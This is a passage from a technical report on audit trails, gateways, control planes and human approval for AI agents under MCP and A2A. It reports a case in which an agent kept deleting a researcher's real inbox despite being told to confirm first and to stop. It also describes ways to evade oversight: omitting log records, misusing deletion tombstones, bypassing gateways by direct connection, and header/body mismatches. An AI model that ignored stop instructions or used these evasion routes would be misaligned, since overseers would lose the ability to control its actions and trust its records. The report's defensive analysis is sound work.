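*AGTP Transparency Log Protocol* (AGTP-LOG), an individual draft (Hood, 2026), uses the RFC 9162 tree and SCITT receipts for agents that communicate through Hood's proposed Agent Transfer Protocol. A "governance platform" issues each agent's identity document, signs statements about the agent and runs the log. The agent never holds the signing key, so it cannot forge or delete entries about itself.

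However, AGTP-LOG would not settle the dispute about the pumps. The draft requires logs to accept five types of event: the issue, revocation, suspension, reinstatement and retirement of an agent's identity. A could learn from the log that C's agent had a valid identity in February, but not which ship the agent booked. Platforms may add other types of event, but the draft defines none for bookings or tool calls.

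The design also requires people to trust the platform instead of the agent. If C runs its own platform, C still signs all the entries about its agent. Hood says a compromised platform could invent agents, refuse valid entries, backdate statements and show different trees to different people. A third party, which Hood calls a witness, could countersign the tree heads, but the draft leaves the rules for witnesses and monitors to a later version.

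The draft also contains a circular step. The log entry for a new agent must contain the agent's finished identity document, but that document must already contain the receipt for the log entry. A later version would have to leave the receipt out of one of the two. The May version was due to expire on 27 November 2026.

### Events that nobody recorded

Hashes, signatures, timestamps and logs protect only records that exist. If C's software blocked the booking of an earlier, more expensive ship and recorded nothing, the trail will give a false picture even if every later record is genuine, signed and logged. *Transformation Evidence and Coverage Reconciliation for Auditable Data Disclosure* (Doğru, 2026), an individual draft, makes the same point about signed access records. A hash chain can reveal that existing records were removed or reordered, but not that a record was never created.

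Records missing from the end of a run are also hard to detect. If C drops the last ten, the remaining records are still consistent with each other. Sharif recommends ending every run with a closing record that gives the number of records, so that a trail without one looks suspicious. But C could drop records and then write a new closing record with the lower count.

**Recording by a gateway.** One response is to have an independent recorder log the agent's actions. Sharif allows agents with weak or unverified identities to record their own actions, but recommends an independent recorder for the rest. The recorder can be a gateway that writes the record before forwarding the request and signs it with its own key, so a faulty or manipulated agent cannot leave out an inconvenient call. Sharif argues that such a recorder has no incentive to omit anything. That is true if someone else runs the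 gateway, but if C runs both the gateway and the agent, C has the same incentive to omit records as before.

A gateway also records only what passes through it. If C's agent has a second, direct connection to the freight company, the gateway won't record a booking made that way. Doğru proposes comparing the gateway's records with information from the system at the other end. In Doğru's main case, an agent reads a database through a gateway. The database keeps its own running counts of activity, and an auditor takes a snapshot of them at the start and end of a period. If the snapshots show activity on a table that doesn't appear in any gateway record, something may have bypassed the gateway, or the gateway may have failed to save its record.

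If a count falls during the period being compared, someone has reset or altered it, and Doğru requires the whole period to fail. In one measured case, a three-second difference between the gateway's clock and the database's made a recorded access look unrecorded, so Doğru requires the result "indeterminate" for such cases unless the operator has declared how far the clocks may differ. The method is also coarse, because one request can cause several database operations. If an agent reads a table once through the gateway and 500 times without going through it, the one record can be enough for the table to pass. If one firm runs both the database and the gateway, it can suppress the records from both.

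**Receipts signed by both sides.** When agent B hands work to agent C, which a different operator runs, each operator can hold evidence against the other. B signs its request, including the deadline, and sends it to C. C returns a signed receipt containing the hash of that request. Each stores the other's signed message, or a hash of it, in its own log. Mih's (2026) draft for a "Checkpointed Local Log" provides for this, as log entries can be hashes of signed records received from another party.

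B and C each hold the other's signature on the handoff, so a record of it survives unless both leave it out. They might do that, since both could want to hide the missed deadline from A. C could also take the request and never send a receipt, so B should not treat the job as accepted until the receipt arrives. A signed confirmation from the freight company would also help, because the company has less reason to protect C.

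Two-sided receipts cover only exchanges between firms. When C's software rejects the earlier ship, nobody outside C takes part, so no outsider can sign a receipt for the decision.

### Finding gaps with spot checks

Where a second account exists, an auditor does not have to compare every entry. The freight company could give A's auditor a list of all the bookings made from C's account. The auditor picks bookings at random and looks for each in C's trail. If a fraction f of the bookings is missing from the trail, the chance that n checks find at least one gap is

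P = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If a fraction f of the bookings is missing, a single check misses the gaps with probability 1 − f, and all n checks miss them with probability (1 − f)ⁿ. If 1% of bookings are missing and the auditor makes 300 checks, the chance of missing every gap is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. For a long list, the number of checks needed hardly depends on the length, so 300 checks work about as well for ten million bookings as for a hundred thousand.

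The number of checks needed rises quickly as omissions become rarer. If one booking in a thousand is missing, A needs about 3,000 checks for a 95% chance of finding a gap. If C has hidden a single booking out of 10,000, 300 checks have only a 3% chance of finding it. Spot checks will therefore probably catch an operator that routinely leaves things out, but can easily miss a single embarrassing event that an operator has hidden. If A knows which booking is in dispute, it should check that one directly.

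The calculation also depends on where the sample comes from. An auditor who picks entries from C's own trail and checks them against the freight company's list will never find the missing bookings. The sample has to come from the freight company's list, which must be independent and complete, and C must not be able to predict which bookings the auditor will choose. Even a good list covers only part of C's work, because the freight company doesn't know about other shippers that C's agent considered and rejected. A gap also doesn't show why the record is missing, and Doğru forbids presenting a gap as proof of intent or of a breach.

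### Keeping private information out of the trail

The main objection to complete logs is that they expose too much. A full trail of A's agent traffic would show what A buys, from whom and at what price, and a competitor could use it to work out when A is short of parts. The trail would also contain personal data about employees and customers. Public logs make this worse. Laurie and colleagues warn that people can search Certificate Transparency logs for website names that are otherwise hard to discover. AGTP-LOG is public by design, so Hood tells operators to keep secrets out of it.

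Like a record in Sharif's format, a SCITT statement can contain a hash in place of a document too sensitive to send to the service. With Mih's Checkpointed Local Log, an individual IETF draft, C reveals even less, because it keeps the whole log on its own machines and releases only a small signed commitment to the log's entire history. Outsiders can then check the order and completeness of the entries C shows them, but they cannot monitor the log themselves.

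Someone can work out the content behind a hash if that content is a short field with few possible values. If C published the hash of an arrival date alone, a competitor could hash every date in February and March and see which one matched. Sharif writes that nobody can reverse the hash of an action's content to recover the original, which is true of long, varied text but not of such short fields. Adding a long random value before hashing, and keeping that value secret, prevents this kind of guessing, but Sharif's format defines its hashes without that step. Birkholz and colleagues also note that an observer may be able to work out the order of events from a log's metadata.

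**Deletion markers.** European data protection law gives people a right to have personal data erased in some circumstances, but changing a record to erase data breaks the chain. Sharif's solution is to destroy the record's content and leave a "tombstone" with its ID, time and link to the previous record. The tombstone also includes the reason for the deletion and the original record's hash, so that anyone checking the chain can see that the next record linked to the original.

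An operator could misuse tombstones to remove evidence. If C replaced its booking record with a tombstone and cited data protection, A would learn that C had deleted a tool call, but not what it contained. If A or the freight company had kept a copy of the original record, it could check that copy against the stored hash. Otherwise, A would need someone with authority over C to review the deletion.

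**Zero-knowledge audits.** A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement about some data is true without revealing the data. C could in principle prove that every booking in its private log had an approval without showing any of the entries. *Zero-Knowledge Audit for Internet of Agents* (Jing and Qi, December 2025) proposes such a system for MCP, called zk-MCP. Agents exchange messages as usual and store copies. After the session, an agent generates a proof about its messages and sends an auditor only the proof, a hash of each message and a count of each message type.

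The design assumes several institutions that an open ecosystem does not have. Jing and Qi describe an "MCP registry server" as the central communication hub, although MCP lets C's agent connect directly to the freight company's server. They also assume a registry of certified AI models, an auditing organisation with no stake in any transaction, and a trusted authority that generates the values agents use to make proofs and auditors use to check them. Anyone who keeps the secret numbers from that setup can forge proofs in systems of this type. Two firms could agree on who should fill these roles, but thousands of operators who have never dealt with one another would find that much harder, and MCP does not require C to take part.

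The system's proofs are also narrow. The program behind them accepts messages of up to 64 bytes in a simple form that names one of eight types. It checks the form, counts the types and hashes each message. A real booking call, with a tool name, port, date and volume, would not fit. Jing and Qi want agents to prove how many tokens they used, for billing, and that their output is authentic, but the program they describe checks neither.

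The zk-MCP paper reports an overhead of less than 4.14% of total communication costs in tests with three language models and sessions of eight messages. The agents generated the proofs after each session, so the messages were not delayed. The result shows that small proofs of this kind are practical. It is weak evidence of how much computation it would take to prove something useful about full-size messages, because the time to generate a proof grew faster than the number of messages.

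Zero-knowledge proofs do not detect omitted messages either. In zk-MCP, the agent chooses which stored messages go into the proof. If C left out the message about the earlier ship, the proof for the remaining messages would still be valid. To notice the gap, the auditor would need the missing message's hash from its sender or recipient.

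## How people approve, block and stop agents through a control plane

A complete audit trail would show firm A in March why its pumps came late, but it would not have stopped the order in February. To step in while agents are working, A needs a control plane. The term comes from computer networking, where the data plane carries the traffic and the control plane sets where it can go. IBM's *What is an agent control plane?* applies the same split to agents. Agents run tasks and call tools in the data plane, and an organisation deploys, monitors and governs them through the control plane. In the pump purchase, the request for a quote belongs to the data plane and A's spending limit belongs to the control plane.

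IBM also counts request routing, agents' memory and software versions among a control plane's functions. Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, describe it more narrowly as an architecture that decides, enforces and records. For human oversight, four powers matter:

- Seeing activity: people can look up which agents are running, what they have done and for whom.
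- Setting rules: people decide in advance what agents may do, such as which suppliers they can use and how much they can spend.
- Approving a single action: the agent waits while a person decides whether one particular order goes ahead.
- Stopping an agent: people end the program or withdraw the credentials it uses to log in elsewhere.

A product may offer some of these powers without the others. For example, a dashboard may show every purchase but have no button to stop one. Withdrawing an agent's credentials leaves its program running, but services that check those credentials reject its requests.

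A rule gives people control only if software enforces it. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who told an open-source agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox anyway, and did not stop when she told it to. Her instruction was only text for the model to interpret, and no separate program blocked the deletions.

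### One order, step by step

Suppose B's agent has quoted €60,000 for the pumps and their delivery, and A's purchasing agent is about to accept. If A routes its agent's messages through a gateway, the order passes through five steps.

1. **Identity check.** The gateway checks the agent's credentials and looks up the employee it is acting for. If the credentials have expired, the order stops here.
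2. **Policy decision.** The gateway compares the order with A's rules. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) recommends a fixed sequence.
3. **Human approval, if the rules require it.** An employee sees the order and decides.
4. **Execution.** The gateway forwards the acceptance to B's agent.
5. **Record.** The gateway stores the order, the rule that applied, the employee's decision and the result.

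*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) divides the policy decision into three steps. Rules that forbid an action apply first and override everything else. Rules that allow low-risk actions apply next, and a person decides on whatever remains. For example, a company might forbid orders from suppliers under sanctions and allow orders below €500 from suppliers it already knows. A €60,000 order from a supplier that isn't under sanctions matches neither rule, so an employee has to decide.

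What the employee sees on screen matters as much as the rule. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends showing a plain-language summary of the action, how easily someone could undo it, the agent's reasons, and buttons to approve, reject or modify it. The screen should also show what happens if nobody answers, and the safe choice is for the agent to pause. For the pumps, the employee would need to see the supplier, the price, and the promised arrival date next to the 1 March deadline.

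The gateway must then send exactly what the employee approved. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) cites research showing that the executed action can differ from the approved one. A can guard against this by storing a hash of the order with the approval and having the gateway check the order against that hash before forwarding it.

### Gateways

A gateway can hold back a message before anyone receives it. Yan built one for MCP. When the agent's software asks a server for its list of tools, the gateway passes each tool's name, description and inputs to a language model, which labels the tool by its consequences, such as spending money or deleting something. The user sets rules in advance that mark these consequences "allow", "ask" or "never". When the agent calls a tool, the gateway follows these rules and forwards the call, asks the user or blocks the call. If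 several rules apply, the gateway follows the strictest, and if none applies, it asks the user.

The labelling is the weak point, because the tool's developer writes the description and no central authority checks that it is complete. Yan compared the model's labels for 120 tools with labels from three people, and simulated a "never" rule for each type of action. The gateway would have let through 14% of the tools it should have blocked, and blocked 4% of those it should have let through. Sending uncertain cases to the user changed these figures to 11% and 7%. Yan deliberately included ambiguous and high-stakes tools, so errors may be rarer in ordinary use. Yan still concludes that the labelling is not reliable enough to serve as a security boundary on its own.

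### Central authorization through an identity provider

A large firm may want to decide centrally which tools its employees' agents can reach. Model Context Protocol's *Enterprise-Managed Authorization* describes an optional extension that gives this decision to the firm's identity provider, the system that already logs employees in to email and other work software. For example, A's agent may need a supplier database that another company runs as an MCP server.

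1. The employee logs in through A's identity provider, and the agent's software receives a token that shows who the employee is.
2. The software asks the identity provider to exchange this token for a grant to use the database. The provider checks A's policy, for instance whether the purchasing department may use the database, and either issues the grant or refuses.
3. The software presents the grant to the database's authorization server, which checks who issued it, whom it is for and whether it has expired. The server then returns an access token.
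4. The agent uses the access token each time it calls the database.

Employees no longer have to authorise each server separately, and an administrator can remove someone's access to all of them in one place. The Agentic AI Foundation notes that access can follow an employee's existing role and group, so it can change when the employee changes departments.

The identity provider decides whether the agent can reach a server, and the token can limit the agent to certain kinds of operation. But the provider does not check each call, so it cannot tell a sensible order from a mistaken one. According to the documentation, revoking access takes effect immediately. But in the published sequence, the software does not check with the identity provider before every call, so an access token issued earlier could keep working until it expires or the database's operator cancels it.

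*EMA readiness*, a developer's article, dates the extension's stable release to 18 June 2026. At launch, Okta was the identity provider, Claude and VS Code were the clients, and seven servers supported the extension, including Asana's and Atlassian's. It is off by default. The Model Context Protocol interest group that collects experience with the extension says it is useful only if the identity provider, the client and the server's authorization system all work together. The OpenID Foundation's *Gartner IAM Summit MCP Security Interop* (2026) set out plans to test whether they do.

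### A registry in practice: Microsoft Agent 365

A registry is a list of the agents an organisation knows about, usually with an owner and a status for each. Microsoft (2026) built one into Agent 365, a control plane that it made generally available to commercial customers in May. The registry covers agents from Microsoft, its partners and the customer's own staff. Microsoft says it also covers "shadow agents", which people use without registering them.

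The documentation for administrators shows how the product divides the four powers. Administrators can open an overview of the past 30 days that shows the number of users, the hours agents worked, and which agents have errors, security risks or no owner. They can also set rules that flag agents without owners or block risky ones automatically, and they can approve or refuse requests for new agents. Microsoft uses "approve" here for admitting an agent to the organisation, so an administrator who approves a purchasing agent has not approved any of its purchases.

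According to the documentation summarised in *Microsoft Agent 365* (Pentyala, 2026), once an administrator uses the "Block" button on an agent, nobody in the organisation can install or use it, and it disappears for those who already had it. For agents made with SharePoint or Microsoft Foundry, though, blocking only makes them unavailable in Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat. To stop such an agent everywhere, an administrator would also have to act in another system.

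Microsoft's own platform could also list some agents that it could not yet stop. WWT's *Microsoft Agent 365 now generally available expands capabilities and integrations*, a copy of the launch announcement, describes a preview in which the registry could find and list agents on Amazon's and Google's clouds, with the ability to start, stop or delete them due "soon". For agents that run locally on Windows computers, Microsoft offers detection and blocking through its device management software, beginning with the open-source assistant OpenClaw.

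### Guardian agents

In the Agent Observability Standard from OWASP, a non-profit that works on software security, another agent, called a guardian agent, reviews the messages. OWASP's *Extending A2A* describes how A's agent would use it. Before contacting B's agent, A's agent sends the complete A2A message to the guardian, which replies "allow", "deny" or "modify" and gives its reasons. A's agent then carries out that decision. When B's agent answers, A's agent has the guardian check the answer too.

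In one of OWASP's examples, an agent tries to send another agent a patient's full record to get a medical diagnosis. The guardian decides that the other agent does not need the patient's identity, so it returns a version that hides the name, date of birth, patient number and insurance number but keeps the symptoms and test results.

The guardian can judge the content of a message, which a spending limit cannot do. But A's agent, not the guardian, sends the message to B, so the protection depends on A's agent asking the guardian every time and following its answer. A gateway that carries the traffic can withhold a message without relying on the agent to obey.

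### CHAP and recorded overrides

In the designs so far, people mainly answer yes or no. In practice, an employee might correct an agent's draft order before sending it, and the only record of the correction, if any, would be in an email or a chat. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (Shahid, Suttie and Black, 2026) proposes a shared workspace in which people and agents work on the same tasks. The June 2026 version is a draft with two working implementations and adapters for MCP and A2A.

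A service called the coordinator receives every message in the workspace. It checks whether the sender is a member and has the authority to do what the message requests, and whether the workspace's rules allow it. If so, it changes the state of the task and adds the message to the log in one operation, so neither can happen without the other.

A reviewer can approve, reject, override, abstain or escalate. Unlike Sharif's audit format, CHAP has a separate entry for a simple "yes". If A's employee changes "delivery in early March" to "delivery by 1 March", CHAP records an override with the exact change, the employee's reason, the resulting text and a hash of the agent's draft. An optional flag shows whether the person refined the agent's decision, as in tightening the date, or replaced it, for example by choosing another supplier. Many refinements suggest that the agent decides well but expresses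 its decisions badly, while many replacements suggest that its judgement is poor.

CHAP also lets a firm introduce an agent gradually. In "shadow" mode the coordinator records the agent's output but does not deliver it. In "trial" mode a person reviews every result, and in "production" mode the firm's policy decides which results need review. People with the right privileges can pause, resume or cancel work. They can also return it to an earlier state, which adds a log entry and keeps the old ones.

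Shahid and colleagues acknowledge that CHAP cannot stop a person from approving something without reading it. CHAP also covers only work that people bring into the workspace. B could join A's workspace, but B's own software would still determine whether B's agent obeyed a command to pause.

### The reference monitor test

A test from 1972 helps to judge how far A can rely on any of these designs. The US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share a computer, and worried that one of them might take control of it. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, reported an expert panel's answer, the reference monitor. Whenever a program tries to use data, a device or another program, the monitor checks the attempt against a list of authorised uses. The mechanism that does this must meet three requirements:

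- It must be tamper-proof.
- The system must always invoke it.
- It must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

Anderson gave a Honeywell computer of the time as an example of failure. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but suspended that check while the operating system did work for the program. Treating the whole operating system as the monitor did not help, because it had 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, far too many to test completely.

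A's gateway can pass if A makes it the agent's only connection to the outside and gives the agent no way to change its rules. The part that makes the final decision should also be a short program. A guardian agent does worse, because the agent under supervision also enforces the decision. An identity provider checks the agent when it asks for access, but not at each call. A registry is only a list unless another program consults it before the agent acts.

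An AI model that reviews actions fails the third requirement, since nobody can test a large language model completely. When Yan had the labelling model classify ten difficult tools ten times each, five received different action labels on different runs. AI reviewers may still catch more than tired people do, but these weaknesses are a reason to put fixed limits, such as a maximum payment, in a small separate program that the model cannot overrule.

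Even a perfect monitor at A would cover only A's side of the purchase:

| Power | A's agent | B's agent | C's agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeing activity | All traffic through A's gateway | Only messages exchanged with A | Nothing, unless B passes it on |
| Setting rules | A sets them | A can set conditions for doing business | A can only ask B to impose conditions |
| Approving an action | A can hold any order | A can decline B's quote, but cannot hold B's own actions | A has no say in the booking |
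| Stopping | A can end the program or withdraw its credentials | A can break off contact and request cancellation | A cannot stop it |

A's strongest power over B is that it can refuse B's quotes. A's gateway could reject any quote that does not name the carrier and the arrival date, and B would have a reason to supply them if it wanted the sale. A has no dealings with C, so it can put pressure on C only through B. If A shuts down its own agent after B's agent has delegated the shipping to C's agent, C's agent can still book the late ship.

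Anderson's panel saw an early form of this problem in computer networks. Each computer accepted messages on the questionable assumption that the sending machine was secure, so a malicious user who controlled one machine might compromise the whole network. The panel had no solution and recommended further research.

### How much can people review?

Human attention limits control even inside a single firm. The work that approvals create is

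W = N × p × t

where N is the number of actions per hour, p is the share that people review, and t is the time each review takes. As an illustration, suppose a firm's agents take 2,000 actions an hour and each review takes 15 seconds. Reviewing everything would take 30,000 seconds, or 8 hours and 20 minutes of work for every hour that passes, so the firm would need nine people who did nothing else. If people review only 2% of the actions, they have 40 to check, which takes ten minutes.

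A reviewer may be able to check a recipient's name in fifteen seconds, but that is hardly enough time to check a €60,000 order. At five minutes each, the same 40 reviews would take 3 hours and 20 minutes.

People also become less careful as they review more requests, which researchers call approval fatigue. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reported that users of its programming agent approve 97% of permission requests. Most requests are harmless, so this rate alone is little evidence of carelessness. Anthropic therefore had 1,053 paid testers work on a coding task, and partway through each session the software replaced one ordinary request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session, but about 5% after testers had seen 50 or more requests.

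The decline within sessions is hard to dismiss, although the testers were not working on their own projects and may have been less careful than with their own files. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it published the figures to explain why it was replacing most manual approvals with an automated reviewer.

Programmers describe similar habits. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115 others, 107 of whom answered questions about permissions. Of these 107, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 20.6% said they approve by default, and 33.6% said they had become less careful over time. These figures are self-reported, and the researchers suspect that the last one is too low. Most (76.6%) said they look more closely at requests to write or delete files or to gain extra privileges.

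Poor explanations in approval prompts also weaken user review. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 31 cases the prompt gave the user too little information, typically showing the command but not what it would do to the files.

### Letting rules choose what people see

The usual answer to approval fatigue is to have rules block what is clearly forbidden and allow what is clearly harmless, so that people review only the rest. Confining an agent to a sandbox, an isolated area where it can do little damage, also reduces how much people need to review. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), Anthropic reported 84% fewer approval prompts when commands inside a sandbox no longer needed approval.

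Fewer prompts do not automatically lead to better decisions. Yan tested this with 113 people who did not work in software. Each supervised an assistant through the same simulated day, in which it took 18 actions. Seven went beyond what the user had asked for, including reading private messages and buying a $25 airport lounge pass. One group had to allow or deny every action, a second saw only the actions an AI reviewer had escalated, and a third wrote its own rules in advance.

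The rules cut the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9. But people who wrote rules blocked only 40% of the unrequested actions, compared with 60% for those who reviewed everything and 54% for those with the AI reviewer. The difference between the rule writers and the AI reviewer group was no longer statistically reliable after correction for multiple comparisons.

Participants chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, so most rules only deferred the decision to them. They later approved two thirds of the unrequested actions they saw, and they had approved 133 of the 148 such actions that went ahead in this group. The group did not feel less in control than the others. These results show that counting prompts is a poor way to measure oversight. However, the study was a short simulation, and Yan recruited some of this group later than the rest, so it can't show how people would behave over months.

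An AI reviewer can do the sorting instead. In Anthropic's experiment, it blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89%. Anthropic made this mode the default for new sessions on individual and team plans in August 2026, but still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), a comparison of commercial agents, mainly objects that users may have little or no control over how such a reviewer decides. Users often have to choose between such a reviewer and a flood of prompts.

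False alarms can also use up the attention that sorting was meant to save. In *Governance Architecture for Autonomous Agent Systems*, Ge (2026) proposes that people review only the actions an AI judge has blocked and escalated. If 1% of actions are malicious, only 22.7% of the alarms from the best locally run judge would be genuine, and reviewers might come to expect alarms to be false.

Errors in sorting and reviewing also compound. If the rules send a share s of harmful actions to people, and people stop a share h of those, human review stops s × h of all harmful actions. With s at 90% and h at 60%, people stop 54%. If reviewers did no better than Anthropic's testers, at 13.6%, they would stop about 12%, even with the rules still sending them 90% of harmful actions.

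People may do better with fewer, larger decisions. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual requests. The difference suggests that they read plans before answering, but it doesn't measure how many dangers they catch, since they may reject a plan only because they prefer another approach.

Any request for review has to contain what people need to judge it. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* warns that this information may lie outside the action itself. B's quote might say only "shipping included", so an employee at A could read all of it without learning that the ship arrives on 8 March. A rule that holds back any order without a confirmed arrival date would help more here than a second reviewer.

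## What MCP, A2A and the draft internet standards require

Firm A can hold back any order that lacks a confirmed arrival date, but that rule applies only to the software A runs. A shared standard could also apply to B and C, which have to follow at least parts of it if they want their agents to work with anyone else's. How much it requires of them depends on its exact wording. The wording on consent, logging and human review is mostly weaker than a quick reading suggests.

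### Consent in MCP

The security and trust section of the Model Context Protocol specification, in the release candidate for the July 2026 version, states that users must explicitly consent to all data access and operations. The host, the application containing the agent, must obtain the user's consent before it invokes any tool. Read on their own, these requirements would have made C's software ask somebody before it booked the late ship.

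But "must" is in lower case here, and the specification's keywords have their defined force only in capitals. A developer who skips the consent step therefore goes against a principle but doesn't break a requirement. The capitals appear a few lines later, after a statement that MCP "cannot enforce these security principles at the protocol level". There, developers SHOULD build consent and authorization flows into their applications, document the security implications, and put access controls in place. This advice doesn't specify what the user has to see, how long a consent lasts, or whether anyone records it.

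MCP cannot enforce consent because the host asks the user internally, before sending any message. The freight company's server receives the same `tools/call` request whether or not anyone at C reviewed the booking. The "user" is also whoever uses the host. Even if C had fully followed the consent rules, its software would have asked someone at C, and the employee at A who needed the pumps by 1 March would not have been told.

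In one MCP feature, elicitation, the question to the user does travel between the server and the client, the part of the host that talks to the server. In an example from Model Context Protocol (2026), a server is about to delete some files. Before finishing the call, it returns the question "Delete 3 files?", and the client repeats the call with a true-or-false answer.

The July version also turned an older recommendation into a requirement. A server may now ask the user a question only while it is processing a request from that user's client, so every question results from something the user or the user's agent started.

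Elicitation is optional for clients, but a server can require it. The specification has an error code for a client that lacks a capability the server needs, so the freight company could refuse bookings from software that can't show the price to a person. That would give the company more influence over C than any of the consent principles do. But the company would still see only the answer, so if C's software filled in "true" by itself, the second call would look exactly like one that a person had approved.

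Until July, MCP's design made it hard for servers that ran without sessions to support elicitation, which lets a server ask the user for input. Supabase, a database company, ran such a server. Supabase's head of product said in the Model Context Protocol release announcement that the new design lets the company's tools confirm with the user before they create a project that costs money or run a query that would delete data.

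### What the July 2026 release changed for oversight

The release of 28 July removed sessions from the protocol. Under the previous version, a client began with a handshake, and the server could issue a session ID that the client then had to repeat on every request. Anyone reading the freight company's log could have used that ID to find everything C's agent did in a session. Each request is now independent, so a server that needs continuity creates its own handle, such as a basket ID, which the model passes back as an ordinary argument in later calls.

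An investigator can find and understand a handle more easily than an ID in the transport layer, because the handle appears among the arguments of each call. But a handle exists only if the tool's developer thought to include one. If two calls share neither a handle nor a trace identifier, nothing in MCP connects them.

Retries are also harder to recognise. The old version let clients resume an interrupted response. According to the Model Context Protocol change list, a broken response stream now loses the request in progress, and the client MUST send it again as a new request with a new ID. If C's connection failed just as its agent booked the cargo space, the freight company's log could contain two booking calls with different IDs. The IDs alone would not show whether C wanted two shipments or had tried twice to book one. The retry label that Nian and colleagues want in audit records would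 distinguish these cases, but developers would have to add it themselves.

The release helps gateways most. Every MCP request over HTTP must now name the method and the tool in its headers, for example `tools/call` and `book_cargo` for the booking. A gateway can therefore count, route or block calls to the booking tool without opening the message body.

C's agent could also get a booking past a gateway that reads only headers, by putting a harmless price lookup in the header and the booking in the body. To prevent this, MCP has servers reject any request whose headers and body disagree. The gateway's block then depends on the server making that check, so a firm that uses a gateway to guard large payments would do better to read the body too. It would have to do so anyway to apply a spending limit, because the two standard headers do not include the arguments, unless the tool's developer has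 had the relevant ones copied into extra headers, which the new version also supports.

The release also standardized the names of three trace fields in each message's metadata, `traceparent`, `tracestate` and `baggage`, which several development kits already used. With common names, a trace that begins in the employee's application can follow a tool call through the client, the server and whatever the server calls next. The trace then appears as a single tree in any monitoring system that works with OpenTelemetry, an open-source set of tools for collecting such data. The change list describes this as a documented convention, and C can leave the fields empty or drop an identifier that B sent without violating it.

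MCP has removed a command that let clients list tasks, which makes it harder to see what an agent is doing. The command was part of an experimental version of Tasks, an optional extension for long-running work. With Tasks, the server answers a call with a task handle, which the client uses to check on the task, supply more input or cancel it. The project removed the list command because, without sessions, a server could not safely limit the list to the tasks the caller was entitled to see. To show people everything an agent has running, a control plane must now save each handle as it arrives. If it loses a handle, it can no longer track or cancel that task.

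### The Logging feature that MCP is retiring

In the same release, the project deprecated a feature called Logging, which is easy to mistake for an audit trail. Logging let a server send diagnostic messages to the client while it worked, such as a warning that a database was slow to respond. The client chose how much detail it received. Under the July version, the client has to opt in to these messages with each request, and a server MUST NOT send any for a request without that opt-in.

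In the pump purchase, the freight company's server would have sent such messages to C's software. The server's developer would have decided what they contained, and C could have discarded them or never requested them. They were a convenience for programmers, so an auditor loses little if they are removed. A firm whose records do depend on them has at least twelve months before the feature stops working.

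The project directs developers to two replacements, both outside MCP. A program on the user's own machine can write to standard error, the text channel programs use to report problems. Other programs can use OpenTelemetry, which gives a firm a common format and a choice of storage. But a firm that sets it up for debugging will get the sampled, short-lived data that Nwodo and Garg warn against treating as an audit trail. A setting in C's own system determines whether C keeps every booking for five years or one request in a hundred for a week.

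### A2A's guidance, and its two waiting states

The principle of opaque execution in the A2A Protocol specification allows B to explain itself but doesn't require it to. B's agent could tell A's agent that it had hired C and which ship C had chosen, but it would still be following the protocol if it didn't.

The strictest requirements in the June 2025 version of A2A's guide for businesses concern the connection. All A2A traffic in production MUST use HTTPS, the encrypted form of HTTP, and a server MUST authenticate every incoming request according to the requirements it has declared. A2A messages contain no information about the identity of the user or client, because the login details travel in the HTTP headers. An agent could therefore save every A2A message it received and still have no record of who sent them.

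Agents that work with other internal systems MUST also enforce "appropriate authorization" before they take sensitive actions. This is the closest the guide comes to a compulsory control over what an agent does, but each operator decides what authorization is appropriate.

The language on record-keeping is weaker. Clients and servers SHOULD take part in tracing and pass on trace identifiers, but the advice on logs and audit trails has no requirement keyword. The advice is to keep detailed logs on both sides, with task IDs and trace identifiers, and audit trails of task creation, critical state changes and agents' actions, especially those with a high impact. This list of events is sensible and would have covered both B's handoff to C and C's booking. But the advice doesn't specify a record format or a minimum storage period, or require anyone to show the records to a customer. The guide also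 "highly" recommends placing an API management system, a kind of gateway, in front of agents that outsiders can reach, again without a keyword.

Following the tracing advice in a chain like this one takes extra care because A2A passes trace identifiers in HTTP headers, while MCP has fields for them in the message's metadata. C receives its job through A2A and makes the booking through MCP, so its software has to copy the identifier from the header to the metadata. If it doesn't, the trace stops at C, the operator A knows least about.

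An agent can use A2A's "input required" or "auth required" state to wait for a person's approval, though A2A has no state specifically for that. B's agent could use "input required" to ask, "The only ship within budget arrives on 8 March. Should I book it?" Both sides see the pause and can record it. However, B's agent decides whether to ask, and A's agent may answer without consulting the employee.

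"Auth required" can be a firmer check. The A2A specification of May 2025 recommended this state for an agent that needs more credentials mid-task, for instance to use another system on the user's behalf. The guide from the following month named "input required" for the same situation. The Agentic AI Foundation's comparison of old and new versions shows that version 1.0 has both states. According to the guide, the client obtains the credentials outside A2A. A person has to act before the task can continue if that means logging in with a code sent to the employee's phone, but not if A's agent already holds a stored key.

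A2A also has an optional Traceability extension, one of four official example extensions. *Governance Gaps in Agent Interoperability Protocols* (Kang and Diponegoro, 2026) describes it as adding correlation IDs, shared identifiers for matching records across systems. For the pumps, such an ID could connect A's task at B with B's task at C even if B's agent left the field for related tasks empty, but B and C would both have to support the extension. The extension defines no tamper-evident log, so at best A would learn which of C's records to ask for.

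The table sorts MCP and A2A clauses by strength. Its A2A entries follow the June 2025 guide and the task states of version 1.0.

| Subject | MCP, July 2026 | A2A |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying the caller | Client's name recommended | Authentication of each request required |
| Help for gateways | Method and tool name in headers required over HTTP | API management advised, no keyword |
| Trace identifiers | Field names fixed, use optional | Recommended; Traceability is an optional extension |
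| Logs | Optional feature, deprecated | Advised, no keyword |
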